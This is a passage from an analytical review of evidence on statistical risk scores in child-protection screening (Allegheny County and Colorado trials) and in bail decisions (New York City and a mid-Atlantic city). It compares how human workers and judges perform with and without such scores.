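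Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with a fully automatic tool "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They compared workers' screening before and after the county introduced the tool and found that the racial gap, initially 10.9 points, fell by 3.3 points. In Stapleton and colleagues' figures the gap fell by only 0.7 points, but those figures cover a shorter period and count children instead of referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest reduction, 6 points, among families with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate. That reduction lasted, while the reduction across all families partly faded over time.

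Both results can be true, because a tool with a large gap of its own can still narrow the workers' gap if it makes them treat the highest-risk Black and White families more alike. But the results have different implications for how to design oversight. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers' discretion, whereas the largest improvement in the later study came where the county had restricted that discretion.

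### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

Since late 2018, the tool has predicted only a court-ordered removal from home within two years. A child whom nobody reports can suffer serious harm without entering foster care. Because removals depend partly on officials' decisions, the predictions of a model trained on them reflect which families the system has separated in the past, whether or not those separations were justified.

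Critics worry most about families whose records can't improve. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that some of the tool's predictors cast permanent suspicion on people. The group reports that the Justice Department was also concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A high score can also help cause the removal it predicts, because it makes an investigation more likely and children are usually removed only after an investigation. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, so they can't point out a wrong input that a busy worker has missed.

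Rittenhouse and colleagues defend removal as a measure of serious maltreatment. When a court removes a child within six months of the hotline screening out a report, they infer that the county left the child in a dangerous home. They also note that investigators don't see the score, so it can't influence the removal decision directly. This avoids one kind of circularity, but an investigator can still share the biases of the officials whose past decisions trained the model. The check using substantiated allegations is useful because it doesn't require a removal, although the agency's own staff decide which allegations to substantiate.

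Allegheny County (2024) also argues that critics should compare the tool with what agencies would otherwise use. Most other American agencies use manual checklists, and about two-thirds of states have a version of one called Structured Decision Making. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a formula over a checklist, especially given van der Put and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't help a worker who must decide whether a high score means that a child is in danger or that the family has a long record with the county. The county's wording makes that decision harder. In 2019, the county said that the tool predicts foster care placement, but its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years".

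That page describes the tool as still in use. Workers now see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number when any score is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under. They can still screen the family out with a supervisor's approval, but they can't tell whether the score was 18 or 20. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child-protection agencies, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The lawsuit is not against the tool, but the group expects the tool to be at issue if the case goes to trial.

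## Colorado: a randomised trial of a child-protection risk score

The Allegheny records could not show whether workers were right to override a correctly calculated score. A trial in Colorado comes closer to showing this, because it compared outcomes for similar children when workers could and couldn't see a score. *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, gives the results for 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected maltreatment between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial took place in one of the state's largest counties, which the paper does not name.

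### A score shown at random

Teams of about six workers, including a supervisor, meet there each weekday morning and choose about 30% of reports for investigation. They hear the caller's account, look up the family's records, and talk until everyone agrees. During the trial, a team member also looked up each report in the scoring tool. For slightly more than half of households, chosen at random, the tool showed a score for every child and displayed the highest most prominently. For the others it showed no score. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

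The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by their estimated chance of entering foster care within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped build Allegheny County's tool, and her colleagues developed it using about 500,000 records from across the state. Its AUC was 0.76. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, compared with 14% for a score of 15. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

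Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's past dealings with child protection, and the current allegation was not an input. State law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. It also forbids investigating a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Because of such rules, the trial had no group in which the score alone determined whether a family was investigated.

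### Fewer injuries, with wide margins of error

Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across Colorado. They counted six kinds of visit that other researchers have associated with maltreatment, including only visits that began at least 30 days after the first report. An "avoidable" emergency visit is one that proper care might have prevented, such as some visits for asthma attacks. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

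| Type of visit | Visits per child, no score | Change with score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills put the fall in injuries at 29% in their abstract but at 21% in their results table and conclusion.

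The researchers also put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". This index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (*p* = 0.046), with a 95% interval from −0.10 to almost exactly zero. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than those who did not.

A few children with very many hospital visits strongly influence this average. About 1.5% of the children in the group without scores (roughly 31) were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% (roughly 16) in the group with scores (*p* = 0.004). At the first group's rate, the second would have had about 20 more such children. The index in this worst 1% ranged from 2.6 to 29, and 20 children averaging a little under 6 would account for the entire 0.05 difference. A version of the index that recorded only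 whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, fell by 0.038 (standard error 0.032), which chance could easily explain. But when Grimon and Mills randomly reassigned the children to groups many times, only about 4% of the reassignments gave a difference in the main index as large as the real one, so the result is still some evidence of an effect despite the extreme cases.

Researchers register their outcomes before they see the results so that they can't pick the most favourable ones. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2022), Grimon and Mills listed hospital visits for any injury in August 2020, before the trial began. They specified the hospital measures in more detail on 22 September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the records arrived. The registry's full list of primary outcomes includes neither the harm index nor whether a child was in the worst 1%. Grimon and Mills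 acknowledge both omissions, and they tried four other ways of combining the visits, which gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

The registered outcomes did include further reports and removals from home, and neither changed clearly. Without the score, 61% of the children were reported again and 3.5% entered foster care; access to the score changed these figures by −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. It also had dozens of registered outcomes, so a few *p*-values near 0.05 could occur by chance. The fall in harm is promising, but I would want to see it repeated before relying on its size.

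### The same number of investigations

Teams investigated about 30% of the children in each group, whether or not they saw the score. The share they investigated hardly varied with the score in either group, so seeing it did not lead teams to investigate more of the children it rated as high-risk. If the score prevented harm, it probably did so by helping teams choose different children to investigate, for reasons other than a high score.

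Grimon and Mills have some evidence for this. Among children whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 lower in the group with scores (standard error 0.033), which suggests that teams with scores were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores and 6% in the other group.

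Their explanation is that the score summarised each family's history, so teams could pay more attention to the new allegation, which the model did not use. This fits Meehl's evidence that people are better at making observations than at combining them. Other researchers have also found that some judges add useful information to a pretrial score.

The teams' notes modestly support this explanation. With the score, the share of cases whose notes mentioned several children or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points (*p* = 0.059), and the share with words about time rose by 4.3 points (*p* = 0.039). However, the time words included "prior" and "past" as well as "new" and "now", so the teams may partly have been talking more about history. The fall in harm was concentrated among the roughly half of reports whose notes expressed uncertainty. This also fits the explanation, though the children in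 these reports had more harm to prevent.

Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, reminded teams to consider the family's past. They had planned to show some teams an explanation of the score, with or without the number, but according to the AEA RCT Registry, their partner organisation found this impractical.

### High risk and large benefit

A child at high risk may gain little from an investigation. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious injury, but a social worker already visits every week, so an investigation would lower the risk only to 38%. Another child has a 15% chance, which an investigation would lower to 5%. A team with time for one investigation would reduce the risk five times as much by choosing the second child.

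Let *Y*₀ be the harm a child would suffer without an investigation and *Y*₁ the harm with one. The level of risk is the average of *Y*₀ among similar children, and the benefit of an investigation is the average of *Y*₀ − *Y*₁. Nobody can observe both *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ for the same child, so estimating the benefit requires an experiment or a careful comparison of similar children. The Colorado model predicted removal from home, so it did not directly estimate either the risk or the benefit.

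Because of this difference, a team that overrode a high score did not necessarily doubt it, as with the Allegheny hotline workers. In the trial county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases.

We can also work out how effective the investigations would need to be for better selection to explain the whole fall in harm. In a hypothetical example, each group has 100 children, 30 of whom are investigated.

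1. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have faced the same average harm if nobody had investigated anyone.
2. The 70 children without an investigation had 0.06 less harm each in the group with scores. The other 30 must therefore have been heading for 0.14 more each (70 × 0.06 / 30).
3. Overall harm was 0.05 lower per child, or 5 in total. The 70 account for 4.2 of this, so the 30 ended up about 0.03 lower each than the 30 in the other group.
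4. Investigations in the group with scores must then have prevented about 0.17 more harm per child than those in the other group (0.14 + 0.03).

That is large compared with the gap of 0.46 between children who entered foster care and the rest. It is possible, because a visit to a child in real danger can prevent much more harm than a visit to a safe one, and the margins of error are wide. Better use of other services may also have helped, although Grimon and Mills found little sign of this in the services they could measure.

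### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the score did better together than either would have done alone. The trial directly tested only the comparison with workers alone. To estimate how the score would have done alone, Grimon and Mills applied a hypothetical rule, which investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, to the group whose teams saw no scores. This gave four kinds of case.

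| Workers | Score rule | Harm under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigates | As observed |
| Did not investigate | Does not investigate | As observed |
| Investigated | Does not investigate | As observed, on the assumption that the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Did not investigate | Investigates | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit, but never below the lowest possible value |

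The third row favours the rule because it assumes that children whom the workers chose to visit would do no worse if the rule skipped them. The fourth requires an assumed benefit from an investigation, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values, applying each one equally to every child. If the assumed benefit is 0.5, a child with an observed index of 0.8 would have an index of 0.3 under the rule, but a child who had no hospital visits could not improve.

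When the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was within the margin of error. When the assumed benefit was larger, the two did about equally well. The assumptions favoured the rule, so this is a respectable result for the workers, but it does not establish that the score alone would have done worse. The estimate for the rule also starts from the harm observed in the group without scores. If that group by chance included a few more children with severe problems, both the main result and this comparison would be too favourable to workers with the score.

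Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation above some high score, as Allegheny County does by default. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had not investigated. When teams could not see the score, these children had a harm index almost 0.6 above the average. When teams could see it, the index was about 0.1 above the average, so teams had apparently got better at identifying the high-scoring children who would be safe. If so, there was less harm left for a compulsory investigation to prevent. This is the trial's most direct evidence on overrides, but it covers only one of the 20 possible scores, and the difference between the groups could be chance (*p* = 0.070). It also assumes that the harm these children suffered indicates how much an investigation could have prevented.

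Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers ordered. This estimate requires fewer assumptions because it concerns only who gets investigated. Their results for Black children are less certain because the sample included only 170 of them. Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others. With the score, the gap was an estimated 13 points smaller, with a standard error of 11. The reduction looked much larger among children with below-average scores, but chance could explain it in the form of the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered.

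### Caseworkers who kept their first decision

Workers in another Colorado county appear to have made little use of a similar score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, recorded soon after the county introduced its tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, and some teams had access to scores. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, a team looked further into a report it had meant to screen out because the score was high (16 in one case, 20 in the other).

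When the score matched their own judgement, the caseworkers accepted it without question. They tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range; one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score was far from what they expected, they looked for reasons it might be wrong. They thought it gave too much weight to old events or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context.

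Some of these reasons were sound. The tool did not include the current report. In four cases, the teams also noted that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had been referred for substance abuse counselling, which is a reason to expect little benefit from a new investigation even if the risk is high. Other reasons were mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them, so a team that discounted a high score because of an old arrest would have been correcting for something that had not affected it. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so we don't know how often the teams were right.

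They also found no association between scores and decisions (*p* = 0.72), and took this as confirmation that the scores seldom made caseworkers reconsider. Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in their own trial, yet children there seemed to fare better. We would see a flat relationship if workers ignored the score, but also if they used it to think more carefully about everything else, and only the children's outcomes can show which happened.

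The timing of the score may also matter. Teams in Douglas County looked at it after reaching an initial decision, so it could only confirm or challenge that decision. Teams in Grimon and Mills's county saw it before they began to deliberate. This difference would explain why the Douglas County teams spent their effort defending a decision, though nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

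The Douglas County transcripts come from a larger randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, access to the score in that trial made workers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The trial had little power to detect effects on the children because it assigned the score by team and day, so each new report gave a family another chance of receiving a score. If that chance were 50% each time, a family with three reports would have only a one-in-eight chance of never receiving a score, and the two groups would become more alike over time.

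Both Colorado counties made decisions in teams, so teamwork alone can't explain the different results. A team may still help, because one doubtful member can reopen a decision. This happened in Douglas County when a caseworker saw the score of 16 and asked colleagues to reconsider a child's cuts. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams gained more from the score, but the effect on harm could have been due to chance, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

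A third trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different pattern from the first two. It gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records, in an experiment with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. The score did change decisions, as foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging, but part of the fall could result from the extra placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

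## New York City: judges and a model on who will miss court

Child-protection workers had to consider much more than the outcome their scores predicted, so their decisions are a poor measure of how well they forecast. Bail decisions in New York City test forecasting more directly. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In most American states the judge considers both whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a new offence. During the years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, New York law allowed judges to consider only whether he would return. (The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study limits this rule to non-felony cases, but the paper itself does not.) Jail also prevents a missed court date almost by definition, so the only unknown is what the defendant would do if released.

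### The cases and the model

Kleinberg and colleagues began with all 1.46 million arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped cases without a release decision, such as those in which the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. This left 758,027 defendants. Of these, 73.6% were released before their cases ended, and 15.2% of those released missed court. A judge who sets bail must also guess how much the defendant can pay, but the researchers treated the process as a single decision to release or jail the defendant.

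Their model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record (including any earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained the model on released defendants from 80% of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 110,938 cases.

Among released defendants in the test cases, the model's AUC was 0.707, only a little higher than the average of 0.681 that van der Put and colleagues found for instruments that predict child maltreatment. But we can't tell from AUC alone whether a model would improve on judges' decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already choose whom to jail. Even a weak model would help if judges released people at random, but no model could do better at the same rate of jailing if judges already jailed exactly the riskiest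 half of defendants.

The judges had more information than the model. They knew all the charges, while the model had details of only the most serious one, and they could see how the defendant behaved and dressed. They also had a simple statistical aid, a recommendation from a local non-profit organisation based on six questions, such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, and a job or school place.

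### The riskiest one per cent

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court. The model had predicted 62.6%, so it somewhat overstated the risk in this group. The judges may have released the safer half of the group, but those defendants were still almost four times as likely to miss court as released defendants in general.

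This doesn't prove that the judges forecast badly, because they may have been very reluctant to jail anybody. At a risk of 56.3%, release makes sense to a judge who thinks a needless detention is at least 1.3 times as bad as a missed court date. But such a judge should not jail people with much lower risks, and the judges jailed some defendants at every level of predicted risk. They might have had private information that the low-risk defendants they jailed were riskier than predicted, or different judges might have had different thresholds. Neither explanation can be tested by looking at one judge's decisions alone.

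### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who happens to be working that day. Their method has five steps.

1. Compare cases from the same courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average.
2. Rank the judges by how many people they release, and divide them into five groups. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and the strictest released 22.3 points fewer.
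3. Compare release rates at each level of predicted risk. Since the defendants are similar, the differences show which kinds of people the stricter judges additionally jail.
4. Start again with the people released by the most lenient judges, and let the model choose whom else to jail, from the highest predicted risk downwards.
5. When the model has jailed as many people as the stricter judges did, compare the numbers of missed court dates.

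The fourth step avoids the selective labels problem, because the model only jails people whose behaviour after release is on record.

Of every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient group of judges jails 171 and the next most lenient group jails 237, or 66 more. All 66 could have come from the 120 defendants the model rated riskiest, but only about 22 did. The other 44 or so had lower predicted risk.

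The table compares the results of the extra detentions with what the model could have achieved. The second row averages the four stricter groups of judges.

| Judges compared with the most lenient group | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates | Fall if the model chose the same number | Extra jailing the model needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
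| All four stricter groups | 13.0 | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

The stricter judges did better than if they had chosen whom to detain at random. But the model would have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates with fewer than half as many extra detentions.

The comparison assumes that people with the same predicted risk are equally likely to miss court whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at noticing signs of risk in the courtroom, they would already have jailed the riskiest people, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict whether people released by stricter judges would miss court. These forecasts should have been too low if the lenient judges were unusually skilled, but they were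 about right.

The researchers also compared each judge's more and less lenient periods. If judges' impressions contained much information about risk, people released in a lenient period should have differed in risk from people with similar records whom the same judge released in a stricter period, but there was no clear difference. These checks make it unlikely that lenient judges are unusually good at judging risk, though the checks are less informative about rare facts that matter in only a few cases.

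### What the model might achieve

Following the model would mean jailing some additional people and releasing some whom judges had jailed. In the published 2018 version of the study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model's ranking could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. For every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed 264 and about 113 missed court. The model could therefore lead to at most about 28 fewer missed court dates or about 110 fewer people in jail.

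These results come from a simulation in which judges always follow the model, and they require an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers used imputation, assigning each jailed defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. To avoid giving the model an unfair advantage, they estimated these rates from cases they had not used to train it.

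Imputation underestimates risk if judges jail people for good reasons that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of young defendants with gang tattoos. If a tattoo is a strong sign of risk, and judges never release anyone with one, then the imputation for young defendants is based only on those without tattoos. The simulation would make releasing the tattooed defendants look much safer than it is.

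The researchers therefore tried increasingly pessimistic assumptions. The most pessimistic was that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, missed court dates fell by roughly 14% and jailing by roughly 19% in the simulation, which are 58.3% and 44.2% of the original reductions. The gain persists mainly because it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes did not have to be imputed.

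The model did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a few poor forecasters don't explain the result. The gains were smaller in a similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009. The model could have cut missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8% at the same release rate, or cut jailing by 24.5% with the same rate of missed court dates and new arrests.

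Logistic regression, an older and simpler kind of model, also improved on the judges in New York, but by less than the decision trees did. The two models often ranked individuals differently. When each was used to list the riskiest 1%, only 30.6% of the cases were on both lists. Of the released defendants on both lists, 60.8% missed court, compared with 54.4% of those listed only by the decision trees and 40% of those listed only by the regression. Whether a defendant is labeled "riskiest 1%" therefore depends partly on which model is used.

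### Other aims

A judge may knowingly release someone who is likely to miss court, for reasons unrelated to court attendance. If researchers score only attendance, the model looks better in the comparison because they have left out the other things the judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this error "omitted payoff bias".

Even if judges were trying to prevent crime, whatever the law allowed them to consider, that would not explain the results, because people likely to miss court were also more likely to be arrested again. Ranking defendants only by their risk of missing court would have reduced new arrests by 11.1% at the same release rate, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%.

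Judges might also have been trying to reduce racial disparities. Under the researchers' main model, 90.1% of people in jail would have been from minority racial or ethnic groups, compared with 88.9% under the judges, but other versions of the ranking could reduce the disparities and still produce gains. The judges' record also gives little reason to think that a concern for equality explains their choices. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) also used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City. It attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to the disparate impact of release decisions, after accounting for differences in the groups' average risk.

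Family circumstances are harder to rule out because the data don't record them. If nobody else can look after a defendant's children, she is more likely to miss court, and the judge is more reluctant to jail her. Compared with the model's prediction, her release would look like a poor forecast even if the judge knew the risk.

### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. They ranked defendants by their predicted chance of release and simulated releasing people in that order. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges, just as models of human forecasters did better than the forecasters themselves in the studies of judgmental bootstrapping.

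If the judges had departed from their routine mostly because of useful information the model lacked, the model should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges often responded to things that didn't predict court attendance, such as their own mood or a defendant's appearance.

Some of the advantage probably came from averaging across judges. Two defendants with the same record could get different decisions because one judge was strict and the other lenient, and a model of all the judges removes this difference. The finding is therefore good evidence that the system's decisions were too variable, but weaker evidence that an individual judge's private information was useless.

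### A test with weaker assumptions

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that the pooled comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only under strong assumptions: that all judges weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for every type of defendant, and that they have equally good private information. He developed a test that examines each judge separately and allows both the weighing of errors and the private information to vary.

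The test asks whether any reasonable aims and any private information could justify a judge's decisions, if the judge's forecasts were accurate. Take defendants of the same race and age group, and assume that the judge weighs errors in the same way for all of them. There is then some threshold of risk, *t*, above which the judge jails people and below which the judge releases them. The judge can use private information to decide which side of *t* a person is on, but two things must still be true:

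- In every group of defendants with similar records, those released miss court at a rate no higher than *t*.
- In every such group, those jailed would have missed court at a rate no lower than *t*.

It follows that no group of released defendants can have a higher failure rate than any group of jailed defendants would have had. In symbols, if *g* and *h* are any two groups of the same race and age,

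failure rate of those released in *g* ≤ *t* ≤ failure rate of those jailed in *h*

If this is false for any pair of groups, no value of *t* is consistent with the judge's decisions. The judge could have done better by releasing fewer people from *g* and more from *h*.

The failure rate of jailed defendants is unknown, but lenient judges' results help set an upper limit on it. If these judges release 90 of 100 low-risk defendants and 18 miss court, the total could not exceed 28 even if all 10 in jail would have missed court too. In this example, a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. At most 14 of the 30 jailed defendants, or 47%, would have missed court. If 56% of the high-risk defendants this judge released missed court, that rate is above the 47% limit and the judge fails the test. The test favors judges because it assumes that the people they jailed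 were as risky as the evidence allows.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the same New York records. Ludwig also co-wrote the earlier study. The analysis covered Black and White defendants seen by the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. This figure represents the five judges who failed the test when the threshold could vary with race and age, after a correction for testing many judges at once. Eight failed when the threshold could vary with race and with whether the charge was a felony. When the outcome included new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges made such mistakes.

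The test allows the threshold to depend on race in order to distinguish racial bias from poor forecasting, not to excuse judges who treat Black and White defendants differently. A biased judge could estimate everyone's risk correctly and still apply a lower threshold to one group.

Judges who failed the test tended to underreact to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. The clearest mistakes all concerned people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed the test in the middle of the range.

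The test can rule out private information as an excuse because it already allows for any such information consistent with the evidence. A judge's decisions could still reflect aims that depend on facts outside the chosen list, such as a reluctance to jail people with children at home. Rambachan shows that some restriction on these facts is unavoidable. If every recorded fact could affect how a judge weighs the two errors, a different threshold for each type of defendant could justify almost any pattern of decisions.

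### How the two findings fit together

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how much a different ranking of defendants could improve the results. Rambachan and Ludwig instead counted the judges whose decisions could not be justified under a wide range of assumptions, so their 20% is a minimum. A judge who passed their test may have forecast well, had other aims, or made mistakes that the test could not detect. Both studies found that judges had trouble distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants. The studies used the same records, so the second is a stricter check on the first, not an independent replication.

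Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who made systematic mistakes with a statistical rule. He scored the results on a measure that combined missed court dates with detentions, and varied how much weight it gave to needless detentions. When the rule decided only the cases of defendants at the two ends of the risk range, the results were never worse than the judges' own under any weighting he tried, and were up to 20% better. When the rule decided every case, the results depended on the weighting, and were up to 25% worse under some.

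These percentages compare worst cases, which assume that the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants are as unfavourable as the evidence allows, so replacing judges entirely might work better in reality. They still suggest that the case for overruling a judge is strongest at the extremes, where the recorded facts are most informative. For the many defendants in the middle, the records give no clear evidence that the judges were wrong. The judges in these studies never saw the model's score, so the results don't show how judges would behave if they had it.

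### What a missed court date leaves out

Lawyers often call the chance that a defendant will miss court "flight risk", but many people who miss court aren't fleeing. They may have no transport or childcare, or may forget the date. Because the record shows only that the person was absent, a mother who couldn't find a babysitter and a man who left the state to avoid trial get the same label, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict both kinds of absence together.

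The difference matters because some of these failures are easy to prevent. In trials, people who received court reminders missed court less often, although their criminal records had not changed. If reminders prevented a fifth of the missed court dates in New York, they would prevent about 23 for every 1,000 defendants without jailing anyone, compared with the 28 that the model might prevent by changing whom judges jail.

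Kleinberg and colleagues treat bail as purely a prediction problem. They argue that the effect of jail on court attendance is known, so the judge needs to know only the risk that a defendant will miss court. That is right if the choice is between jail and ordinary release. If the court can also send reminders, pay for a bus ticket or arrange supervision, it faces the same problem as the Colorado teams, because a risk score doesn't measure how much each option would help a particular defendant. A successful reminder programme would also make an older model overestimate the risk.

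These questions have become more important since New York State adopted a bail reform in 2019, which took effect in 2020. According to *Deterrence Effects*, a study of the city's supervised release programme, most defendants can no longer be held on money bail or detained before trial, so judges must release them either without conditions or under supervision. Rambachan and Ludwig caution that their results come from the old system and may not apply to the new one.

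Judges must still aim to "reasonably assure the principal's return to court", but the statute also lists many factors they must consider. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) notes that some of these factors may have no empirical relationship to court attendance. A judge who follows the list could therefore forecast less accurately than one who ignores parts of it. A researcher comparing that judge with a model would again have to distinguish poor forecasting from compliance with the law.

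## Judges who override a pretrial risk score

In many American courts, the official who sets bail sees a risk score for each defendant and may disregard it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined whether judges improve on the score when they override it, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that has given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings as the published article, covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

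### What the judges saw

Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest before the case ended. The scores came from a simple points system based on facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. Only the new-arrest score determined whether the report recommended detention or release. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else.

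Overrides were common. Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The report also listed facts that the scores did not use, such as details of the alleged offence, the defendant's address and any concerns noted by the pretrial services officer. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on video from jail. The extra information judges had was therefore mostly on paper, and the study provides little evidence about what a judge might learn by watching or questioning a defendant.

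### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Some overrides reflect only a judge's leniency or strictness, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would commit misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 15%, and the judge's discretion has added five percentage points to the misconduct rate. For a more lenient judge who releases 95, the algorithm would release the 95 with the lowest scores.

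The judge may have jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would release, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes as follows.

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off, such as the lowest-scoring 80%.
2. Among arrests at the same time and place, it is close to random which judge gets which case, so each judge's defendants from this group should be about equally risky.
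3. For each judge, calculate the share of the group released and the misconduct rate among those released.
4. Draw a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its value there estimates what the misconduct rate would be if judges released the whole group.
5. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

For example, if the misconduct rate is 10% under judges who release 80% of a group and 11% under judges who release 90%, the line reaches 12% at full release. At most cut-offs many judges released nearly everyone, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

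### How most judges did worse

Overrides raised misconduct by defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have if it had released the same share of defendants, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is the less certain of these results. Random release would give the average misconduct rate for all defendants, which the researchers estimated at 14.7%. The rate among people whom judges released was 15.9%. Judges released about 83% of defendants, so these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean that judges jailed safer people than they released. This is possible, but the 95% confidence interval for the 14.7% estimate runs from about 12.7%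 to 16.7%, and at its upper end the jailed defendants would have been riskier than the released ones.

The table shows how both results changed in other versions of the analysis.

| Version | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| A flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
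| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

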